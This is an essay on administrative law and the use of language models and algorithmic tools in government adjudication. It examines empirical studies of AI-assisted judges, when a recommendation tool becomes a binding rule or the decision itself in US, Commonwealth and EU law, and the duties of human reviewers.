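The vendor's instructions to the model, which staff never see, are a policy choice for the agency, much like the threshold that turns a risk score into "detain" or "release". Suppose the law lets an agency waive the repayment of an overpaid benefit in cases of hardship. If the vendor instructs the model to "apply the regulations", the model might rarely propose a waiver in its drafts, but if the instruction is to "reach a fair result", it might propose waivers that the regulations do not allow. The agency cannot count on correcting either tendency by asking the model to give reasons.

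In a related experiment on contracts, reported in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waived their rights and shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally correct and morally right.

These three models are older than the best ones Posner and Saran tested, and a newer model might balance law and justice better. GPT-5's results give no sign of this, but they come from a single dispute.

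Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) similarly reports that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and treats this as a sign of greater accuracy. That inference is doubtful because someone who gave every defendant the judges' average sentence for that case would score perfectly on this measure, even if the average was too harsh or a judge had a good reason to depart from it.

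### Do officials already decide by rule?

A model that applies fixed rules would change adjudication less if officials already applied fixed rules too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate decided whether to release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or to set cash bail.

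The researchers looked for a small decision tree that reproduced each magistrate's decisions. Each tree was a chain of at most five yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, they found a tree that matched at least 85% of that magistrate's decisions.

That figure overstates how well the trees predict decisions, because the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of the good trees for that magistrate could predict. If we count the removed cases as failures, a tree that matches 85% of the rest matches only about 70% of all decisions. Manchanda and colleagues justify the removal by citing 100 of these cases that they checked by hand. In every one, they found either an error in the records or information that the magistrate had but the data lacked. For example, one defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

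But magistrates used individual judgement in some of the removed cases. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence in the second was much worse. It is more accurate to say that the magistrates usually followed simple patterns and departed from them when they saw a reason to in the details of the case.

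In similar cases, the magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but matched another magistrate's decisions only about 55% of the time. If benefits examiners resemble these magistrates, giving them all one model could replace many private rules with a single shared one. The outcome of a claim would then depend less on which examiner decided it. However, a mistake that one examiner used to make could be repeated in every similar claim, and no colleague's different decision would reveal it.

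How a language model handles exceptional cases depends on the information it receives. A model that reads only database fields would miss the defendant's time in custody, just as the decision trees did. If the model had the magistrate's notes, it could find that fact but might not give it any weight.

### From the model to the official

None of the experiments above tested whether officials who work with these models also decide more by rule. Posner and Saran, and Katz and Zamir, compared models with people but did not study people using models.

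Studies of people with AI assistance have mostly measured speed and quality. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to review with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both, or neither. Highlighting alone cut review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summaries made no difference to speed or quality. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that AI made about 100 upper-level students faster and better at certain legal tasks. Neither study measured whether the students gave less weight to facts outside the rule.

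Law students would also be poor subjects for that test. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the war-crimes appeal to 31 federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy but not on the law, while the students showed the opposite pattern. If students already follow the law closely, a model cannot make them follow it much more closely, so an experiment on students could find no effect even if the model had a large effect on experienced officials.

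The largest experiment with working adjudicators took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. JudgeGPT is an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to Pakistani statutes and judgments.

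The researchers estimate that a district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 6.3% more cases a year than it otherwise would have. This estimate is less reliable than a direct comparison of individual judges would be, because it compares whole districts and covers less than a year after the first training. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

In the logs of what judges typed, nearly 60% of requests were for information, such as an explanation of the law. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the model to do part of the deciding, for example by asking what the right decision was or having it write an order with little input from them. These are shares of requests, not of cases, and judges may have rejected the model's answers.

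The study did not test whether judgments became more rule-bound, and the steady appeal rate does not show whether they did. A litigant who loses because a judge strictly applied a clear rule may have few grounds for appeal, so a shift towards rules could even reduce appeals.

A draft that leaves out hardship may have some effect on the decision, because keeping its reasoning takes less effort than replacing it. But Colorado's adjudicators edited most of the model's drafts, and the child-welfare teams in Douglas County readily dismissed scores they disagreed with. An experienced official who knows that a model's drafts tend to leave out hardship might look for it more carefully.

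An agency could test this by using the instructions that had such a strong effect in Katz and Zamir's study. It would give examiners the same claims, some with hardship and some without, in a field where the law lets hardship count. One group would work unaided. A second would receive drafts from a model instructed to apply the regulations, and a third would receive drafts from the same model instructed to consider fairness as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardship raises the share of waivers by 30 points among unaided examiners, by 12 points in the second group and by 35 in the third. The examiners would then have adopted the model's way of deciding. If the difference were about 30 points in all three groups, the examiners would have kept their own way of weighing hardship despite the drafts.

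### What adjudicators may do with language models

Few US judges say they use language models to decide cases. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges in a survey had used an AI tool in their work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 30% of judges in the same survey used AI for legal research and 7.3% to summarise text or audio, but only 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". The percentages suggest that about 110 judges answered, in which case 1.8% would be two judges.

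The line between these uses is less clear than the survey's categories imply. A judge who reads a summary before the file may not think that the summary informs the decision. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner predicted that judges would increasingly rely on AI behind the scenes without always acknowledging it. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. An official who adopts a model's reasons could therefore be signing an explanation that was not the basis for the result, whether or not those reasons satisfy the law.

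US immigration judges are agency adjudicators because their courts belong to the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR). In August 2025, EOIR's acting director, Sirce Owen, issued a policy memorandum on generative AI. According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *EOIR Policy Memorandum (PM 25-40) on Use of Generative AI* (2025), the memorandum does not ban the technology from immigration proceedings or require anyone to disclose using it, and individual judges or courts may adopt their own standing orders. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR Acting Director issues guidance on the use of generative AI* (2025) adds that EOIR might later make formal rules, or that its appeals board might set guidelines in a published decision.

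Much of the memorandum concerns lawyers who file documents with invented citations. It also mentions two US judges who withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers questioned their accuracy. Neither judge confirmed using AI, but EOIR thought the errors looked like the work of a language model. The memorandum notes that EOIR prohibits the unauthorised use of AI services on the department's equipment, while the wider federal policy is to speed up AI adoption. Because the prohibition covers only unauthorised use, it would not by itself stop an immigration judge from asking an authorised model to draft the reasons for a deportation order.

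Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and preserve human oversight when they use it. In Canada, a practice notice on AI in Immigration and Refugee Board proceedings went to the board's head for signature in July 2026.

Training may change behaviour more than a general instruction to stay in control does. In Pakistan, judges who were taught to use the assistant devoted a larger share of their requests to summarising and improving text, and a smaller share to open legal questions, than judges who had the assistant but took only the general course. Mehmood and colleagues welcome this because invented citations are more likely in answers to open questions, though a summary can still leave out a decisive fact.

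## When does the law treat a recommendation as a binding rule or as the decision itself?

Officials can be free to reject a tool's output and still almost never do so. Courts sometimes look past that formal freedom, but the legal question varies by jurisdiction. American courts usually ask whether the agency should have invited public comment before it bound its own staff. Courts in Australia, Britain and other Commonwealth countries ask whether the person who holds a legal power actually used it. Under EU data protection law, a score can itself be the decision if the body that receives it relies on it heavily enough.

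### The American test: is the agency open to argument?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a US federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Agencies can skip this "notice and comment" process for interpretations of existing law, general statements of policy, and rules about their own organisation or procedure. Because the process is slow, agencies are tempted to issue binding rules as "policy", and courts have to decide whether a policy is really a rule.

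A clear example is *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. The case concerned the clean-up of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Companies could use their own method if it posed no unreasonable risk, but the regulations did not explain how to measure the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered two ways in a guidance document. A company could use a single toxicity value of 4.0, which the agency would accept without further justification, or it could calculate cancer and other risks separately, covering six listed kinds of harm.

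The court asked whether the guidance imposed rights or obligations, and whether it genuinely left the agency's decision-makers free to use discretion. The two questions overlap, because if officials apply a statement automatically, it creates obligations too. An agency can fail the test through the wording of its guidance or through its conduct. Wording was decisive in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), where the D.C. Circuit complained that the whole of a guidance document on monitoring air pollution read "like a ukase", a tsar's decree. The judges in *McLouth Steel* (1988) had addressed conduct, saying that a statement binds if the agency is "simply unready to hear new argument".

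The EPA lost because of its wording. Two of its defences resemble ones an agency might offer for a decision tool. It argued that applicants could choose between two methods, but the court replied that they still could not use a third. It also pointed to its promise to consider unusual applications case by case, but the court thought this did not loosen the rule for ordinary ones. The same defences could fail for a tool that lets an examiner choose only between "deny" and "refer", with a special procedure for unusual cases.

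An agency can better defend its tool as non-binding if every screen has an override button that officials can really use. The EPA did not claim that it had ever accepted an application outside its two methods, whereas most agencies with decision tools could point to at least some overrides. It is hard to say how many would be enough. The rate at which officials agree with the tool does not settle this, because they might have reached the same results without it. A court would learn more from how often supervisors reverse overrides, how much extra work an override takes, and whether decisions change when the agency rewrites the tool.

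### How the disability grid lawfully binds adjudicators

An agency that fails this test has made a procedural error, so it can generally readopt the same policy after notice and comment. A properly adopted rule can bind firmly, as Social Security's disability "grid" does.

A person qualifies for disability benefits only if they can do neither their previous work nor any other substantial work that exists in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Before 1978, vocational experts testified at hearings about which jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government then published a table of rules. Each rule directs a conclusion about whether suitable work exists for a particular combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

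The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this table in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a back condition. An administrative law judge found that she could still do "light work", had a limited education and had held only unskilled jobs. The table's rule for that combination was that enough jobs existed, so he denied her claim. A lower court wanted the agency to name particular jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

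The Court divided the decision into two questions. The first, what Campbell could do, was specific to her, so the agency had to decide it on evidence at a hearing. The second, how many jobs exist for people with given abilities, was the same in every case, so the agency could answer it once, by rule. Claimants had filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, and the Court saw no reason to reargue the job market at each hearing. It also relied on safeguards that allowed claimants to offer evidence that the grid did not fit them and required judges to apply a rule only if it described the claimant accurately.

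Many algorithmic tools answer the kind of question that the Court left to the hearing, such as whether a particular veteran's illness came from military service or whether a detainee will flee. These questions concern individuals rather than general facts about the economy, so *Heckler* gives little support to an agency that wants a model to settle them in advance, even if the agency first invites comments on the model. Commenters could also read the grid and see which facts led to which result, which they often cannot do with a statistical model.

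Campbell's case shows how a lawful rule can lead to a bad decision when it is applied to a fact that nobody has properly investigated. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". Another had written that she could lift only up to 10 pounds, while light work under the regulations meant sometimes lifting 20. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the ruling, pointed out that the administrative law judge rejected the second report and never asked her how much she could lift. If she had shown that she could not do light work, she would have been entitled to benefits under the grid. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, after considering emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

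Rules also go out of date, so an agency that fixes an answer in advance has to keep checking that the answer is still right. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Social Security Administration had not fully implemented a new source of occupational information by December 2025 and relied on job data last updated in 1991.

If no grid rule directs an outcome, adjudicators use the grid as a "framework" rather than a binding rule, and the Social Security Administration requires them to support a finding of "not disabled" with evidence that the person can adjust to work that exists in significant numbers. A decision tool could likewise control the result only where its inputs fully describe the claimant.

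### Is Social Security's claims template a rule?

State examiners make the first decision on a disability claim and record it in a standard document called the Disability Determination Explanation. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that software for recording such decisions can amount to a rule that the agency never put out for public comment. If the software gives examiners no way to enter legally permissible reasoning, that reasoning never appears in the record, and a reviewing court has no reason to ask why it is missing.

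Talbert's main example, eCAT, is out of date. The program took examiners through a series of screens and required fields, but the Social Security Administration noted in a September 2024 comment on its *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)* that eCAT no longer exists. Examiners now complete the explanation in the newer DCPS, so Talbert's argument has to hold for that system.

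The Social Security Administration's current instructions use mandatory language but leave examiners room for judgement. Under *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026), examiners "must" address a series of matters and choose one of four results: disabled, not disabled, no determination, or transfer. The EPA's guidance was struck down because of similar wording, but these four options do not rule out any result that the statute allows. Examiners also have to explain in their own words how they used judgement to resolve an issue, and they may not rely on boilerplate about a claimant's symptoms. The list of medical findings in the agency's *Rationale Preparation (Initial Claims)* (2026) includes an "Other" category, so it is not exhaustive.

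The usual reply to Talbert is that the software only organises work, and judging by these instructions, that is mostly right. But the instructions do not establish how the screens behave, and a form with a free-text box can still make one argument much harder to enter than another. The agency can also change the template quickly. It rewrote the instructions in March 2026 with effect "upon receipt". That is normal for office procedure, but it would be a problem if a change removed a line of reasoning that the regulations permit.

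Talbert's strongest evidence is that eCAT version 9.0 stopped examiners from inadvertently using grid rule 204.00 to direct a result. The block may have only enforced the manual, which tells examiners to use that rule only as a framework when a claimant's limitations have nothing to do with strength (Social Security Administration, 2024). In that case, it prevented a legal error and added no new policy. It would be more troubling if the block also stopped examiners from using the rule where the regulations let it direct the result, because that would be a substantive change made in code.

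The template may have affected outcomes as well as paperwork. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) describes eCAT's purpose as documenting the analysis and ensuring that adjudicators consider all relevant policies. A related audit, quoted on the blog Social Security News, examined adjudicators who could decide many claims without a doctor's signature. They had approved more claims than the national average, but in a sample of 500 cases, the approval rate of those who used eCAT was closer to that average. The tool was not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if eCAT did bring examiners closer together, it may have done so by reminding them of rules that already bound them, as the agency intended.

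### The missing "release" option

In 2017, ICE removed release from the outcomes its detention tool could recommend. Talbert considers this a stronger example than the template, and he is right, because removing a lawful outcome is hard to explain as a way of organising work.

On paper, though, the new version did not bind officers, because they kept the legal power to release people. A challenger would have to rely on how officers acted in practice. Hausman's finding that releases roughly halved is better evidence of binding effect than a high agreement rate, because it shows that decisions changed when the software did. But officers may also have been responding to orders from their superiors. Those orders could themselves be an unlawful rule, but the challenger would then be contesting the orders rather than the tool.

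*CropLife America v. EPA* is a useful precedent. The EPA had considered certain studies on human subjects case by case, then issued a directive ending that practice. In 2003, the D.C. Circuit held that the directive was a binding regulation issued without notice and comment and struck it down, which restored the case-by-case practice. ICE similarly changed its tool from recommending release in some cases to recommending it in none. But ICE's officers could still consider everything in the file, and a court might find that decisive. If a challenger won, the natural remedy would be to restore the previous version of the tool, whose release recommendations officers had often rejected.

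Talbert would require public comment on a system only if officials must use it in decisions about protected interests, its design limits the reasoning permitted across cases, and that structure is part of the record that courts review. The last condition keeps the proposal from covering every office program, but it could exclude ICE's tool, because immigration judges did not see its output. An agency should not be able to avoid the duty to seek comment by keeping its tool out of the record.

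Frequent software changes create a further difficulty. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal test for when an update amounts to amending the rule a system applies. ICE revised its scoring in 2014, 2015 and 2017, so the public would have learned little about the tool officers were using in 2017 from a single round of comments in 2013.

### Fettering and delegation in Commonwealth law

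In English law and the systems descended from it, an official given discretion by statute may adopt a general policy but may not "fetter" the discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department's policy was to refuse grants for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal because the department had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

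Fettering discretion is close to the American idea of an agency that isn't ready to hear new arguments, but public consultation doesn't fix the problem. An agency that consults widely on a tool and then forbids staff to depart from it has still fettered their discretion, unless legislation removes that discretion. The American grid was lawful partly because Congress had given the government broad authority to make such rules.

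A second restriction is that an official cannot hand a statutory power to someone else without legal authority. Under the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 English case, courts have long accepted that a minister's staff can act in the minister's name, because ministers could not decide everything themselves. Neither software nor the vendor that sets its threshold is a member of staff. If officials must adopt the software's output, the agency needs a statute that lets a program decide. If they may reject it, the output is formally only advice, and a challenger has to argue that officials treated it as more than advice.

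Both doctrines are hard to apply to an official who agrees with every recommendation. An official who reads each file and is persuaded each time has not fettered her discretion, but one who makes identical decisions because she believes she has no choice has failed to exercise hers, even if that belief is mistaken. A court cannot distinguish the two by their decisions alone, so it needs evidence about instructions, workload and what happens after an override.

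### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

An Australian tax dispute raised the more basic question of whether a decision requires a human mental process. Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest, and the request went to an officer, Ian Celantano.

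Celantano spoke to Pintarich and then entered information into a "template bulk issue letter". The computer produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid the full sum by the deadline. The tax office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

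In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant. But they held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano, the tax officer, had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The office had therefore made no decision about the interest and could still refuse to cancel it.

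Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter and signs it without noticing the typist's mistake has still made a decision, and he saw no difference in this case. He warned that automation was making the traditional picture of decision-making "an artefact of the past", and he thought officials should not be able to disown a letter by giving evidence about their private thoughts.

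Kerr's argument is more convincing for cases like this one, because people who receive an official letter cannot check what its author was thinking. The majority replied that such mismatches would be rare. That was doubtful even then, and large systems can now repeat an error thousands of times, as happened with the VA's automated notices to survivors.

The ruling stands because the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Tax Institute, 2018). Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, presents the case as a test of whether traditional doctrine still suits digital government. The article *Deliberation and automation* calls for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision". The majority left some room for such a reading by accepting that its general description of a decision might not apply to every legal issue.

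How the case applies to an official who clicks "accept" on a recommendation is less clear. Celantano never considered the interest, whereas an examiner who approves a proposed denial at least intends to deny the claim. A court would probably find that the examiner had made a decision, however little thought she gave it, and then ask whether she had fettered her discretion or ignored something relevant. If nobody looked at the claim, the majority's test suggests that there may be no decision. That could hurt claimants in two ways. The agency might disown a favourable letter, and a claimant who received an unfavourable one might have nothing to challenge except the agency's failure to decide.

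Legislation can remove doubt by treating a computer program's decision as the agency's own, as in an Australian business names statute that Kerr cited. Practice at the US Social Security Administration also depends less on anyone's state of mind. The Social Security Administration (2026) defines an adjudicator as an employee with delegated authority, but treats adjudication as occurring "automatically and simultaneously" when staff process a claim completely through its electronic systems.

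### When a score is the decision: Article 22 and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An agency will usually need to rely on the last exception, which requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards.

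In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve every output. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, had given a bank a score for someone the bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

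Part of the Court's reasoning was that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the bank would be the decision-maker but could not explain the score, while the company that could explain it would owe people nothing under Article 22. That concern is weaker if an agency runs its own tool, since the same body is then responsible for both the score and the decision. The rest of the reasoning still applies, because a benefits office can draw on a score just as strongly as a bank can.

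Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a program that predicted each job seeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. The groups would guide what support people received, but counsellors would make the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, and a federal administrative court lifted the ban that December. Three years later, shortly after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling. It held that the counsellors' formal power to decide was not enough to avoid Article 22, and that the lower court had to establish how far the computed chances would actually determine what the counsellors did.

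Reliance depends on how the program's output affects the decision, so an agreement rate cannot measure it. SCHUFA does not set out how courts should measure reliance. Its finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals is not conclusive, because a bank might have refused many of the same people after reading their files. An experiment that hid the score in some cases, like those with bail judges, would give a court better evidence.

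Poland's former system for profiling job-seekers would have been easier to classify, because a person's profile determined what help they could apply for, even if staff disagreed with it.

### Does human review satisfy these tests?

Agencies often respond to all these doctrines by requiring a person to review the output. The table applies the cases' reasoning to three arrangements. Most entries extend that reasoning by analogy, since the American cases concerned documents and SCHUFA concerned a private lender.

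| Arrangement | United States | Commonwealth | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool decides and no official looks | The policy in the software may need notice and comment | In Australia there may be no decision, unless a statute lets a program decide | Article 22 applies if the effects are significant |
| An official must adopt the output | Probably a binding rule | Probably fettering or unauthorised delegation, unless a statute allows it | The output is probably the decision |
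| An official may override but seldom has time to check | Depends on whether the agency is open to argument | Depends on whether the official considers the case | Depends on how strongly the official draws on the output |

A review requirement moves an agency from the first row to the last, where the answer depends on how the review works. If reviewers have thirty seconds per file, the agency has little basis for claiming that they considered the case, even if they signed the decision. If they have the time, evidence and authority to disagree, the agency has a good defence under all three bodies of law.

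Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and some immigration decisions. A tool that performs only a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles individuals. This exception is the European counterpart of the argument that software merely organises work.

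As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and immigration, so Article 14 may not bind agencies until then. Article 22, by contrast, has applied since 2018.

A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 governs how US federal agencies use AI and, as Caputo notes, also directs them to speed up that use. It classes a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal, though officials can grant waivers.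 "Principal basis" is close in meaning to "draws strongly", and an agency could misjudge it for the same reason, by looking at who signs the decision instead of what changed the result. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, a claimant may be unable to enforce it in court.

### Can officials do the overseeing?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies of this kind. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argued that such policies rest on a false assumption, because research gives little reason to believe people can do what the policies require. People struggle to judge how good a prediction is, they often override predictions they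 should have accepted, and explanations do not reliably help.

Green also objects that oversight rules can make matters worse. An agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. The vendor and the managers who chose the tool escape much of the responsibility, although they had more control over its errors than the official did.

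Much of the evidence on explanations, warnings and bail judges' overrides supports the first objection. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of a bias does not necessarily remove it.

Not all the evidence supports Green. Child-welfare hotline staff caught some of their tool's errors, and Colorado's adjudicators improved on the model's questionnaires. These officials needed information about the case that the software didn't have, but they didn't need to understand how it worked. A claims examiner's review is also most likely to be useful when the examiner has such information.

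Another reply is that accuracy is only one reason to have an official. A person can hear a claimant's objection, notice that a rule does not fit and answer for the result. Fettering law protects the official's ability to do these things, and would do so even if the official made slightly more mistakes than the machine. But this reply doesn't justify a nominal reviewer, because someone who has no time to read the file is no more able than software to hear an objection. Campbell's hearing also shows that even a judge with a duty to inquire may fail to ask the question that decides the case.

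Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For a benefits tool, the agency could plant known errors in a sample of files and count how many its examiners catch at their normal pace. If they caught only 10%, the agency could hardly rely on them as a safeguard, even if the law let them override the tool's recommendations.

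## What must the adjudicator consider, record and disclose?

An official who is free to reject a recommendation still has duties towards the claimant. Consider again the veteran with the damaged knee. The tool recommended "deny" because it missed a ship medic's handwritten note on page 87 of her file. Suppose the examiner agreed and refused the claim, and the agency's system still holds the "deny". The veteran might then ask:

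- Did the examiner have to look at the recommendation?
- Could it count as evidence?
- Would the examiner have had to explain a departure from it?
- Does it belong in the administrative record?
- Must the agency show it to her and let her answer it?

Few laws mention algorithmic recommendations, so most of the answers come from rules written for witnesses, medical reports and staff memos.

### Formal hearings and informal decisions

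Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must hold a formal hearing that resembles a trial if another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". All other adjudication is informal, and the Act imposes few requirements on it. Visa officers and first-level benefits examiners nearly always use informal adjudication.

| | Formal hearing | Informal decision |
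|---|---|---|
| Must the adjudicator look at the recommendation? | Only if it is in the record | Not unless the agency's own rules say so |
| May it count as evidence? | Yes, if relevant | Yes |
| Must she explain a departure? | She must give reasons on every material issue | She usually owes only a brief statement of why the claim failed |
| Must it enter the record? | Yes, if the decision rests on it | Probably, if she considered it, but the agency may claim a privilege |
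| Must the claimant see it and be able to answer? | Yes, if the decision rests on it | Only if due process or another law requires it |

The Supreme Court has discouraged judges from adding to the procedures that the Administrative Procedure Act requires in informal adjudication. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), a lower court had faulted an agency for not telling a company what material it would rely on or letting the company respond. The Supreme Court reversed because the Act does not require those steps in informal adjudication. Other statutes sometimes require more. When the VA refuses a claim, it must send the veteran a letter that summarises the evidence, lists any findings in the veteran's favour, identifies the missing elements of the claim and explains how to obtain the evidence used.

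### Considering the claim and weighing the output

The Act does not require an examiner to consider an algorithmic recommendation, but a court can set aside her decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts without considering whether to require airbags alone. Under the standard from that case, which Ascher and Lewis quote in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores "an important aspect of the problem", or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

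*State Farm* concerned a general regulation, but courts apply the arbitrariness standard to individual decisions too. An examiner who never read page 87 because she trusted the tool has ignored an important aspect of the knee claim, and it is no defence that the software missed it too. She does not have to open the recommendation if she has read the whole file. The standard also covers factors that a tool introduces. If the software used the veteran's postcode and the law makes the veteran's address irrelevant, an examiner who follows the output may be relying on a forbidden factor without knowing it.

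In a formal hearing, the decision needs "substantial evidence", meaning evidence a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The Supreme Court has interpreted this standard generously. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), it let reports from doctors who had not testified support the denial of a disability claim, partly because the claimant could have called them for questioning. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), it held that a job expert's testimony is not automatically disqualified when the expert keeps the underlying data private. A secret model's output might therefore be admissible, but the claimants in both cases had the chance to question the experts, and a party cannot question a model's score in the same way.

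A recommendation to deny, given without explanation, should carry little weight even if a judge admits it, because it is a conclusion drawn from documents the adjudicator already has. If she counts the discharge examination as evidence against the claim and then also counts a recommendation based on that examination, she has counted the same fact twice.

### Explaining departures and keeping the record

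A formal decision must state findings and reasons on all material issues of fact, law and discretion. If the tool recommended "grant" and the judge refused the claim, she would have to explain why the claim failed. If the veteran's lawyer relied on the recommendation, she would be wise to answer that argument too. The nearest precedent is *Universal Camera* (1951), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency's decision may look weaker if its own hearing examiner reached the opposite conclusion. But an examiner's findings get much of their weight from the examiner having watched the witnesses, whereas the tool only processes the file.

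The Act requires reasons for a refusal whether or not the tool recommended it. If an agency demands an explanation only when staff override the tool, that difference comes from the agency's own policy, not the Act.

For formal hearings, the Act makes the transcript, exhibits and filings the "exclusive record for decision", so a judge may not rely on a "deny" recommendation stored outside that record. The Act does not define the record of an informal decision. Courts generally expect it to contain what officials considered, directly or indirectly, but let agencies withhold internal advice so that staff can speak frankly. An agency would have a weak case for withholding an algorithmic recommendation by comparing it to a colleague's memo, because the prospect of disclosure will not change what the software recommends. It would have a better case for withholding an examiner's own comments on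 the recommendation.

If the record omits the output, the veteran will struggle to find out about it another way, because courts have rarely allowed anyone to question officials about how they reached a decision since *United States v. Morgan* (1941).

### Idaho's secret scoring booklet

The Constitution can require more than the Act. The government may not deprive a person of property without due process, and courts treat benefits that someone already receives as property. In *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), where the VA had relied on an improperly altered medical record, a federal appeals court extended this protection to veterans applying for disability compensation. Courts apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is due, weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including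 cost.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho applied this test to a benefit formula. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received Medicaid money to live at home or in the community. An assessor recorded answers about each person's needs, and software used them to calculate an annual budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for the other answers to reach a total that her care plan had to fit.

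When the state cut budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain the reductions. The state called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs. The court halted the cuts and made the state disclose how it calculated budgets.

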